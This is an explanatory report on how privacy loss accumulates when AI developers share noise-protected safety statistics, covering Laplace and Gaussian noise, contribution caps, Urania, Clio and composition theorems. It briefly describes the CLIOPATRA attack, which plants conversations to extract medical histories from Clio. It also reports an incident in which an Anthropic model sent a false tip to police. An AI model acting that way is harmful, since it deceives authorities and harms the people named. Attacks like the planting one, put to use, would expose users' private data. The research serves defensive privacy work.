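# How Privacy Loss Adds Up When AI Developers Repeatedly Share Noisy Safety Data

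## Safety-data sharing and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single person, account or organisation from published statistics. To stay within the limit, a publisher adds random noise to the figures before releasing them. According to *Differential Privacy*, a primer for readers without mathematical training (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2017), the idea dates from 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple were all using versions of it by 2017. Unlike older ways of protecting statistics, differential privacy expresses the limit as a number, so someone who publishes figures about the same accounts every week can use rules called composition theorems to calculate how much the protection has weakened.

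Differential privacy could help developers share safety data about artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep records of accounts they have suspended for misuse and weaknesses their red teams (testers who attack a model on purpose) have found. A fraudster banned by one developer can open an account with another, so a single developer may see only part of a campaign. Pooled counts would show more of it. But the counts come from records about customers, open investigations and the developers' own failures, which developers have reasons to keep private.

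### What developers share now

The main existing channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began work in July 2023. In March 2025 its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to act autonomously.

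Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted the exchange. According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, they may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, including threat detection, model evaluation and incident response. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from about a year after the signing, gives the best idea of what has been shared. It mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures. It plans to bring in developers from outside its membership.

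The Forum therefore describes an exchange of artefacts. Neither the update nor the brief mentions statistics with noise added, which is understandable given the Forum's purpose. An engineer who wants to block a jailbreak needs the jailbreak itself, not a count of how often people tried it. Counts help answer other questions, such as whether a kind of misuse is growing, or whether a fall at one developer coincides with a rise at another. In its May brief, the Forum also warns against burdening participants with information that lacks context or clear relevance to their decisions. A bare weekly count could easily fit that description unless the developers first agree on what belongs in each category.

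Several groups called for wider sharing during 2026. In interviews and a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority for AI security. Gekker and colleagues regard the Forum as a partial solution, with gaps in its membership and in the operational detail it handles, and favour a dedicated sharing centre like those in finance and energy. They also call for privacy-preserving ways to share incidents, such as anonymisation, aggregation and access control. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for a centre where government and industry would pool information about AI threats, and cites related proposals from three policy institutes. In August, more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange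 (SAFE) to take confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The proposal was still a draft open to outside contributions when Muncaster (2026) described it in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

Reporting to governments has moved faster than sharing between firms. US federal guidance from October created voluntary channels for reporting to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Developers can use them to report cases in which an AI agent overstepped its controls, or nearly did (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The European Union has its own reporting rules, but these do not require developers to share the lessons with one another. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*,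 a think-tank brief from September, urges policymakers to close this gap.

Competitors that share safety data also have to consider competition law. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes a bill from two US senators that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies. The same three developers plan to start their own safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No public account of these efforts describes a regular exchange of differentially private counts, so one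 has to infer what such an exchange would achieve from the mathematics and from measurements in other fields.

### How names and totals give people away

Anonymisation, the first technique on Gekker and colleagues' list, has a poor record. Nissim and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched Massachusetts patient records without names to the Cambridge voter roll, using only birth date, sex and postcode. In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by 650,000 anonymised users. The *New York Times* soon identified one of them. AOL withdrew the file, but copies remained online.

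Even totals, which look safer because no entry in them belongs to one person, can reveal information about an individual. Nissim and colleagues give an invented example. In March, a professor writes that 202 of a university's 3,005 freshmen come from families earning over a million dollars a year. In April, a colleague who hasn't seen the first article reports 201 out of 3,004. A student who reads both and finds out that John dropped out in between learns something about his parents' income. Either article alone would have been harmless. If the professors had published noisy counts, such as 204 and 199, the student could not have reliably inferred anything from the difference.

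The same arithmetic would work on counts of misuse. Suppose a rival hears that a company has lost access to a model. If the exact count for malware development goes from zero to one that same week, the rival can guess why. An attacker running the only campaign of its type could watch for the same change and learn that someone had detected it, perhaps while the developer was still gathering evidence. A developer that contributes to a total can also subtract its own count, and if there are only a few contributors, the remainder comes close to revealing a single competitor's count.

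Dates can also harm a developer. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report helps a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. In one case Hoefer gives, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained only about the delay. Exact weekly counts, if grouped by date of detection, would record part of that chronology for every incident they include.

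### An example with six developers

The following example is invented. Every week, six developers count the accounts they have suspended, restricted or warned in each of 20 categories of misuse, such as phishing or malware development. They send the counts to an aggregator, which adds them up, adds random noise and publishes one combined table of 20 figures. The unit of protection, meaning what the noise must hide, is one account. The strength of the protection is epsilon 0.1 per weekly table, covering all 20 figures together. The amount of noise needed depends on the contribution cap, a limit set in advance on how much one account can add to the table.

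A yearly table would be easier to protect, but it might not be very useful. Gekker and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities in AI systems can become irrelevant within months as the models change, which makes fast sharing more valuable than in other industries. But sharing tables frequently also makes the running total of privacy loss a problem.

### The definition

Let D be one week's account data from all six developers, and let D′ be the same data with one account added or removed. Let M be everything that the aggregator does to the data, including the noise. Then M satisfies differential privacy with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair D and D′, and for every set S of possible tables,

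Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero and ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so the aggregator is at most about 10.5% more likely to publish any given table with the account in the data than without it. The bound also holds in the other direction, because D and D′ can be swapped in the inequality. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, which is the form Nissim and colleagues use.

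Because the bound holds for every such pair, it protects an account that is the only one in its category as fully as one that resembles a thousand others. The definition concerns the procedure M rather than the appearance of the published table. An exact count of 204 and a noisy count of 204 look the same, so nobody can tell by inspecting the figure whether it is private.

S can be any set, such as exactly those tables that would lead a bank to drop a particular customer. Nissim and colleagues consider someone who has a 5% chance of being refused insurance if a medical database does not include him. If ε is 0.01, including him can raise that chance to at most 5.05%, however the insurer makes its decision.

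### Epsilon as a bound on odds

Suppose an observer knows about every other account and wants to learn whether one particular account is in this week's data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the table multiplies the observer's odds that the account is included by the ratio of the table's probability with the account to its probability without it. When δ is zero, the definition caps this ratio at e^ε. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is at most ε.

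An observer who starts at 50% can end with a belief of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or about 52.5% after a single weekly table. The columns below for ε = 1.2 and ε = 5.2 correspond to twelve and fifty-two weekly tables, assuming that the same account can appear in all of them and that the epsilons simply add up, which is the crudest composition rule.

| Belief before | Ceiling at ε = 0.1 | Ceiling at ε = 1.2 | Ceiling at ε = 5.2 |
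|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 64.7% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 76.9% | 99.5% |

The top row perhaps matters more, because at ε = 5.2 the definition no longer rules out that an observer who starts with almost no suspicion ends up believing the account is probably in the data. Nissim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that ε should lie between about one thousandth and 1. That range includes one weekly table but, counted this way, excludes a year of them. These figures are upper limits that hold against any attacker, and a real attacker may fall far short of them.

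Strictly, "belief before" means what the observer would believe after seeing a table computed without the account, because statistics can be informative about people who are not in them. Nissim and colleagues describe a woman who knows that her friend John drinks red wine and reads a study linking red wine to a type of cancer. She now thinks John's risk is higher, and would think so whether or not he took part in the study. Likewise, if the weekly table shows that phishing has doubled, a bank may look harder at all its new customers. Differential privacy does not prevent such inferences, and a table from which nobody could learn anything would not be worth publishing.

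The guarantee also applies to whatever unit the publisher chose. If the unit is one account, the data with and without a customer who runs twelve accounts differ by twelve units, so the inequality applies twelve times. Starting from 50%, the ceiling for that customer as a whole is already about 77% after a single table.

### Delta and later processing

Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure. Nissim and colleagues describe it as controlling the probability of a privacy breach, and mention one in a billion as a suitable size. To see why it has to be so small, suppose an aggregator holds 100,000 accounts and each week publishes the complete record of one account picked at random, instead of a noisy table. Changing any one record affects the output with probability 1 in 100,000, so this procedure satisfies the definition with ε at zero and δ at 1/100,000, even though it exposes somebody every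 week. For δ to mean much, it must be far below one divided by the number of accounts. If each account instead had a one-in-a-billion risk of exposure each week, the aggregator would expose an account about once in 10,000 weeks.

The guarantee still holds when readers process a published table after the publisher loses control of it. Suppose a reader rounds the figures, compares them with a voter roll, or feeds them to a model along with everything else on the internet. Call this processing f, and let T be any set of possible results. The result of f falls in T exactly when the published table belongs to S, the set of tables that f turns into members of T. The inequality holds for every set of tables, including S, so the processed result satisfies the definition with the same ε and δ. If f involves chance, the argument applies to each way the chance could fall, and hence to the average.

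Sweeney needed only a second file to undo the anonymity of the patient records. A second file, or an attack invented ten years later, doesn't weaken the guarantee of a differentially private table, as long as f has no access to the raw accounts. Next week's table is computed from the raw accounts, so it adds another 0.1 to the privacy-loss bound for any account that appears in it again.

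## How one summary is made private

An epsilon of 0.1 sets the strength of the protection. To convert it into an amount of noise, the aggregator also needs to know the most that one account can change the table. The developers fix this maximum beforehand by agreeing on a unit of protection and a contribution cap.

### Caps and sensitivity

Suppose the developers count each account once, in the category that best describes what its owner did. Adding or removing an account then changes only one of the 20 figures, by 1. The sensitivity of the table, meaning the most that one account can change it, is therefore 1. The aggregator receives only totals and cannot check that each account was counted only once, so each developer has to ensure this before sending its counts.

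Sensitivity depends on the rule, not on the week's data. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, give the example of a survey in which 100 firms each report the share of their computers that have the latest security patch. One firm can move the average by at most 0.01, by going from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity is 0.01 even if every firm reports about 0.9. They call it an error to work out sensitivity from the contents of a particular database. An aggregator that made this error might notice that no account had appeared in more than three categories this week, and set the noise for three. It would have added more noise if an account had appeared in twelve, so readers could tell from the noise level that no account had.

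### Laplace noise

The Laplace mechanism adds to each figure an independent random number x with probability density

p(x) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b), where b = Δ₁ / ε

Δ₁ is the sensitivity, measured by adding up the absolute changes in all the figures, and b is the scale of the noise. In the example, b is 1/0.1, or 10.

To see why this satisfies the definition, suppose a category's true count is c without a certain account and c + 1 with it, and the aggregator publishes y. The noise was y − c in the first case and y − c − 1 in the second. These values differ by 1, so their densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^0.1. The account does not affect the other 19 figures, so they do not change the ratio, and epsilon is 0.1 for the whole table. If an account can change several figures, the factors multiply and their exponents add, which is why Δ₁ is a sum.

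The chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t/b). At scale 10, about 95% of errors fall within 30, so in a table of 20 figures about one will be off by more than 30. An error of 30 changes a count of 4,000 phishing accounts by less than 1%, but noise at this scale makes a count of 4 unreliable. The aggregator would publish a negative number for it about a third of the time, and would publish 4 or more for a category with no accounts about as often.

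The aggregator can replace negative figures with zero without weakening the guarantee, because this only changes figures that are already private. But it biases the figures upward. An empty category would average 5 instead of 0, and ten empty categories would add up to about 50 accounts that do not exist. According to Clark and colleagues, the US Census Bureau had the same problem with its 2020 census and published two sets of statistics, one with only non-negative whole numbers and one with the unaltered noisy figures. Developers who want to add up categories or weeks would need the unaltered figures.

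### Accounts that count in several categories

Some people misuse AI models in more than one category. If an account may count in up to five categories, the sensitivity rises to 5 and the noise scale to 50, so 95% of errors fall within about 150. The aggregator has to add this much noise even if hardly any account counts in all five.

But a tight cap can make counts too low. Suppose 600 accounts developed malware this week, but 200 of them did more phishing than malware development. With one category per account, the malware count drops to 400 before the aggregator adds any noise. The published figure would have little noise but would be about 200 too low. With five categories per account, it would be 600, give or take 150. A cap of two might be best here, but the developers have to choose the cap before they see the data. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes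 this as a tension between bias and variance, and notes that a tight cap cuts off the most unusual contributors, who may be the most interesting. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) offers methods for choosing a cap that come within a factor of two of the best choice when the list of categories is fixed.

Caps also require developers to keep account identifiers they could otherwise delete, because developers need the identifiers to tell whether a phishing report and a malware report concern the same account. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that this conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary.

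Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve, copes better with accounts that touch many figures. It depends on a different sensitivity, Δ₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an account in five categories, Δ₂ is √5, or about 2.2, where Δ₁ is 5. The classical formula for the standard deviation of the noise, valid when epsilon is below 1, is

σ = Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

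Delta has to be above zero here. With Laplace noise, the ratio between the two densities never exceeds e^ε, but with Gaussian noise it keeps growing as the noise gets more extreme, and delta has to cover those rare cases. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the classical formula adds more noise than necessary. They derived the exact condition, in which Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t:

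Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ

A computer can search for the smallest σ that meets the exact condition. In the paper's experiments, this removed at least a third of the variance. For the weekly table, with epsilon at 0.1, delta at one in a billion and one category per account, σ falls from about 65 to about 50. The table below gives the range that contains 95% of errors, and its Gaussian column uses the exact condition.

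| Categories per account, at most | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±30 | ±98 |
| 5 | ±150 | ±220 |
| 20 | ±600 | ±440 |

Laplace noise is clearly better for a single table with a cap of one or even five. Gaussian noise becomes better at about eleven categories, and it has further advantages when the aggregator publishes many tables.

### Reports, accounts and customers

So far the unit of protection has been one account. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, stresses in draft guidelines that a privacy guarantee depends on this unit as well as on epsilon.

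Suppose the developers publish the number of misuse reports instead of the number of accounts. One account can generate at most 30 reports a week, and one corporate customer can hold at most 12 accounts. The aggregator could set epsilon to 0.1 for a single report, for an account or for a customer:

| Unit protected at ε = 0.1 | Laplace scale | 95% of errors within | ε for a whole account | ε for a whole customer |
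|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 10 | 30 | 3 | 36 |
| One account | 300 | 900 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| One customer | 3,600 | 10,800 | 0.008 | 0.1 |

Protecting a customer also protects each of its accounts, but protecting individual reports protects accounts much less and customers almost not at all. In the top row, an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that a very active account was in the data could end up at 17%. For a customer with an epsilon of 36, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In the bottom row, however, the noise would obscure a count of 4,000. The epsilons are worst cases, and an account with only two reports would have an epsilon of 0.2 in the top row.

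Companies that publish private statistics protect different units. Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, describes a Facebook dataset on shared links that protects single actions, such as one user viewing one post. Facebook set the noise so that 99% of users also had a stated guarantee for all their actions together, while the most active 1% had less protection. The same compromise would be awkward for misuse data, because the most active accounts may well belong to campaigns that developers are still investigating.

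Other units are limited to a period of time. Google's mobility reports protected what a user contributed in one day, and a LinkedIn service protected what a user contributed in one month. The unit for the weekly table is one account in one week.

### Turning free text into counts

Misuse reports usually contain prose, and an aggregator cannot add random noise to prose as it can to a number. The simplest solution is for each developer to sort its reports into categories from a fixed list, by hand or with a language model. The aggregator can then add noise to the number of reports in each category. But this method finds only the kinds of misuse already on the list.

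Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises conversations with chatbots, using categories it finds in the data. A language model first condenses each conversation into a sentence, and a second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations lie close together. A differentially private clustering algorithm then picks centre points for groups of conversations. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, but never publishes these assignments.

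Urania next adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a language model chooses keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, with a contribution cap of five keywords per conversation. The system counts how often each keyword occurs, adds whole-number Laplace noise with a sensitivity of 5, and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another language model then writes a summary of the cluster. Its only input from the cluster is these keywords, so the summary adds nothing to epsilon.

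Liu and colleagues prove that the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so thousands of clusters add no more to the total than one would. The keyword list also needs protection, since a rare word on it could identify someone. The system can build the list privately, which adds to the total epsilon, or take it from public conversations.

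Urania was tested on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and compared with a simplified version of Anthropic's Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. The loosest setting used an epsilon of 10 for clustering and 5 for keywords, while the strictest used 2 and 1. Cluster sizes and the keyword list each added an epsilon of 1, bringing the totals to 17 and 5. From the loosest setting to the strictest, the share of the non-private system's topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting used 50 times the epsilon of the weekly table.

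A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private system's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it scored both systems below 1.4 out of 5 when it rated their summaries separately. In one case, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system described the cluster as Russian language support, while Urania described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the keyword list may have lacked the word "Russian". Urania's summaries could also miss a new kind of misuse if the list lacked words for it.

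Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100 invented ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, take this as evidence of significantly stronger protection. But the experiment had only 200 runs, half with the sensitive conversation and half without, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.05. The proof is therefore a much better reason to trust Urania than this experiment.

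Urania performs better with more data, because the clusters grow while the noise stays the same size. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They published roughly 800 clusters and many other statistics with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. They chose the conversations at random, which can lower epsilon because any one conversation will probably not be in the sample. This bound applies to a single conversation, so for someone with 50 conversations in the data it would be 2. Six developers' misuse reports for one week would probably be a far smaller dataset.

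### Clio's thresholds

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, also groups conversations and describes each group, but it has no epsilon. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich prose descriptions. The system relies on four layers of protection instead. A language model summarises each conversation under instructions to leave out private information. The system then drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the remaining clusters has similar instructions, and another model removes any description that still contains private details. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no cluster contained private information.

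Thresholds can fail in ways that noise does not. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. The system withholds the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract to find that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not consider this harmful unless it exposes a person, small group or organisation. In a table of misuse, a reader could be looking for exactly that kind of hidden single account.

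Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted, and what they extracted was almost always correct. (Kairouz also helped design Urania.) Anthropic had separately given a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published clusters, and the team could not identify anyone. The company considers planting conversations impractical, because outsiders learn the sampling period only afterwards and few of their conversations would end up in the sample. Annamalai and colleagues are not convinced that this rules out their attack. A weekly exchange could not rely on the same defence anyway, because everyone would know the period and the counts would include every account. Differential privacy does not need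 that defence, because its bound holds for every possible dataset, including one that an attacker has filled with planted accounts.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the thresholds and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. To ban a spam network, staff need to know which accounts belong to it. Another developer could learn of a rise in spam from a differentially private table, but would still have to find the accounts on its own platform.

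### Red-team findings

Findings from red teams suit this format much less well than misuse counts, partly because there are few of them. If the red teams of six developers found 40 serious weaknesses in a month, spread over 20 categories, each category would hold two on average. Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 would add errors of up to 30 or so. Even an epsilon of 1 would add errors of up to 3, more than the average count.

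Counts also leave out how an attack works, which a developer needs to know to block it. One reliable way around a safeguard may matter more than hundreds of failed attempts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with outside researchers in which the company shared most categories of misuse but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Red-team findings consist mostly of such descriptions.

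Automated red teaming produces large numbers. If a developer ran 10,000 attacks and 400 succeeded, noise of scale 10 would blur the 4% success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. But that noise hides only the result of a single attack, which hardly anyone needs to hide. The developer is more likely to worry about revealing its overall failure rate, and hiding that takes far more noise because the noise must mask all of the developer's results together. A direct exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's is better suited to sharing the findings themselves.

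## How privacy loss adds up over repeated releases

If a developer warns the same account every week, that account appears in all 52 of the year's weekly tables. Each table has an epsilon of 0.1, but an observer can collect all of them and average out much of the noise, because it differs every week. Composition theorems give an upper limit on what the observer can learn from the whole series, but some give a much tighter limit than others. For a year of daily tables with the same amount of noise, the simplest theorem gives a total epsilon of 36.5 and the most exact gives 10.3.

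The theorems below assume that the developers decide in advance how many tables to publish and what epsilon each will have. If they decide as they go, separate rules apply.

### Adding the epsilons

Basic composition is the rule behind the totals of 1.2 and 5.2 used earlier. If k releases have epsilons ε₁ to εₖ and independent noise, their total epsilon is at most ε₁ + … + εₖ. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a proof of a few lines. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one account, and any series of tables y₁ to yₖ. Since the noise is independent, the probability of the series is the product of the probabilities of its tables, so

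Pr[y₁, …, yₖ given D] / Pr[y₁, …, yₖ given D′] = product of the k single ratios ≤ e^(ε₁) × … × e^(εₖ) = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ)

The proof requires only the noise to be independent, so the accounts can be the same every week. If the releases have deltas, these add up too, so 52 tables that each have a delta of one in a billion have a total delta of 52 in a billion.

When delta is zero, no smaller bound than this sum holds in every case. If a developer counts the same account under phishing every week and the Laplace noise is positive every time, each published figure is above the true count. Each such figure is exactly e^0.1 times as likely with the account as without it. After 52 weeks, the observer's odds that the account was counted have grown by a factor of e^5.2, the most the sum allows.

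But this hardly ever happens, because the noise is positive only half the time. The chance of twelve positive draws in a row is 1 in 4,096, and the chance of 52 in a row is about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. In a real year, many of the published figures would fall below the true count, and each of those would be evidence that the account is absent. With noise of scale 10, a weekly table has a maximum privacy loss of 0.1 but an average of only about 0.005.

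The total loss therefore behaves like a random walk. Each table moves it up or down by at most 0.1, with a slight drift towards the truth. After 52 tables, the drift is about 0.25 and the typical spread around it is about 0.7, so the maximum total of 5.2 would be extremely unlikely. The drift grows in proportion to the number of tables, while the spread grows with the square root of that number.

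### Advanced composition

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem. It ignores the most extreme outcomes in return for a small extra delta, written δ′. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it for k releases that each have the same ε and δ:

total epsilon = ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

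total delta = kδ + δ′

The square-root term accounts for the spread in privacy loss, and the other term accounts for the drift. When epsilon is small and k is moderate, the square-root term dominates, so quadrupling the number of releases roughly doubles the total privacy loss.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a somewhat better total. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced it as a reformulation of an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum. Let Z be the privacy loss of a table drawn at random from data that include the account. A release satisfies the definition with parameter ρ (rho) if, for every t ≥ 0,

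E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ)

where E stands for the average over the noise. A loss that followed a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ would meet this condition with equality. The definition therefore keeps large losses at least as rare as that bell curve would make them, without requiring the loss to have its exact shape.

Steinke uses it to derive advanced composition. Any release with epsilon ε and no delta satisfies the definition with ρ = ε²/2. The losses of separate releases add up, so e^(tZ) for the whole series is a product of independent factors. The average of such a product is the product of the averages, which means that the rhos simply add. At the end, the aggregator converts the total back:

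total epsilon = ρ + 2 × √(ρ ln(1/δ))

Each weekly table has a rho of 0.005, so the total rho for a year's 52 tables is 0.26. With a delta of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and the total epsilon is 0.26 + 2√(0.26 × 13.8), or about 4.05. This total is lower than under advanced composition because the drift term, 0.26, is only about half as large. The spread term is the same.

Rho depends on the square of epsilon, so it also makes unequal releases easy to compare. Suppose the developers add four quarterly tables, each with an epsilon of 0.3. Each quarterly table uses as much rho as nine weekly tables, and the four together raise the total epsilon for the year from 4.05 to about 5.4. Basic composition would give 6.4.

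### The exact total

Both formulas give upper limits that can be tightened somewhat. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact limit for releases with equal parameters. It treats the observer as someone testing whether the account is in the data, who can err by concluding that it is there when it isn't or by missing it when it is.

Their proof replaces every release with the flip of a biased coin, which gives the right answer to "is the account in the data?" with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 52.5% when ε is 0.1. For any release with that epsilon, and any two datasets that differ in one account, someone who saw only the coin's answer could generate tables with exactly the same probabilities as the real release. Processing an answer cannot add information to it, so k releases cannot reveal more than k flips. Flipping the coin is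 itself a release with epsilon ε, so no theorem that uses only the epsilons can give a lower total.

If Y of the k flips are right, the privacy loss is ε(2Y − k). Chourasia, Javaid and Sikdar (2024), in *Laplace Transform Interpretation of Differential Privacy*, write the delta that belongs to a total epsilon of t in a form that is easy to compute. For releases without a delta of their own, it is

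δ(t) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(t − ε(2Y − k)))]

with the average taken over the number of right answers. A computer can then search for the smallest t that keeps δ(t) within one in a million.

The limit still holds if an observer chooses each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones, provided the epsilons stay fixed. Kairouz and colleagues prove that geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise that can be added to counts, reaches the exact limit. The exact total would therefore not overstate the loss for an account that changes one figure in every table.

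### Twelve, 52 and 365 releases

The table below gives the total epsilon for an account that appears in every release, where each release has an epsilon of 0.1. Basic composition needs no delta, and the other columns use a total delta of one in a million.

| Releases | Basic | Advanced | Zero-concentrated | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 52 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
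| 365 | 36.5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

For 12 monthly tables, basic composition gives a lower total than either square-root formula, and the exact total is only 0.002 below it. The gap is this small because all twelve coins give the right answer about once in 2,300 tries. A delta of one in a million is far too small to cover an event that common, so the total has to account for it. The chance that every coin is right doesn't fall below one in a million until there are 22 releases.

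The advanced and zero-concentrated formulas need even more releases to improve on basic composition, because they have to cover losses far into the tail of the distribution. With this delta, √(2 ln(1/δ)) is about 5.3, so the spread term is 5.3 × 0.1 × √k. Basic composition gives 0.1 × k, which is smaller until k reaches about 28. Once the drift is included, the zero-concentrated total falls below the basic total at 31 releases, and the advanced total does so at 35. A smaller delta raises these thresholds. With a delta of one in a billion, advanced composition gives 5.19 for a year of weekly tables, while basic composition gives 5.2.

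Under basic composition, an observer who starts the year with a 1% suspicion about an account could reach 65% after 52 tables. The exact total of 3.24 limits this to about 20%, except in very unlikely outcomes. In the coin model, the probability that the loss exceeds 3.24 is about five in a million. This is higher than the delta of one in a million because δ(t) gives little weight to losses just above t.

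Murtagh and Vadhan calculated exact totals that were 30–40% below the advanced ones. In the table, the exact total is 38% lower for 12 releases and about 25% lower for 52 and 365.

### Unequal releases and newer theorems

Murtagh and Vadhan extended the exact result to releases with different epsilons and deltas. Each release becomes a coin with its own bias, so the calculation has to consider every possible set of right answers, which for 56 different coins means 2⁵⁶ sets. They proved the problem is #P-complete, which means there is almost certainly no fast way to solve it exactly. But they found an algorithm that approximates the answer to any chosen accuracy in reasonable time, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

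The calculation is much easier when there are only two kinds of release. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) gives an exact method for combining any number of releases at one epsilon with any number at another. This method would suit a programme that tightens its epsilon halfway through the year. For the 52 weekly and four quarterly tables, an exact calculation gives a total of about 4.1, while the zero-concentrated formula gives 5.4.

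Cadir and colleagues also deal with releases that satisfy two guarantees, such as both an epsilon of 0.3 with no delta and an epsilon of 0.15 with a delta of 0.02. Using both guarantees gives a lower total privacy loss than using either alone. In their example, older methods came close to the exact total for three releases but greatly overestimated it for 20. Using both guarantees would not help with the weekly tables, since their Laplace noise has a single guarantee of 0.1, and Gaussian noise already has an exact formula.

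The original form of the Kairouz theorem gives totals only in steps of 2ε. For the weekly tables those steps are 0.2, so the aggregator would have to report 3.4 instead of 3.24, and for daily tables 10.5 instead of 10.3. Murtagh and Vadhan rewrote the theorem in 2015 to work for any total, and the 2024 version by Chourasia and colleagues gives the same numbers. The 2024 paper's more useful addition is probably a recursive formula that adds one release at a time, each with its own epsilon and delta.

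At these numbers of releases, replacing the advanced formula with an exact calculation is worthwhile, but the choice between the 2015 and 2024 versions of the exact calculation makes no difference.

If developers let analysts query their systems directly instead of publishing fixed tables, an analyst could switch between several systems, using an answer from one to choose a question for another. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that the advanced and exact totals still hold in this case if every system has a delta of zero. For systems with a nonzero delta, they proved only the weaker result that the epsilons add as in basic composition and the total delta can be up to e^ε times the sum of the deltas, where ε is the total epsilon. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7.

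### Privacy accountants

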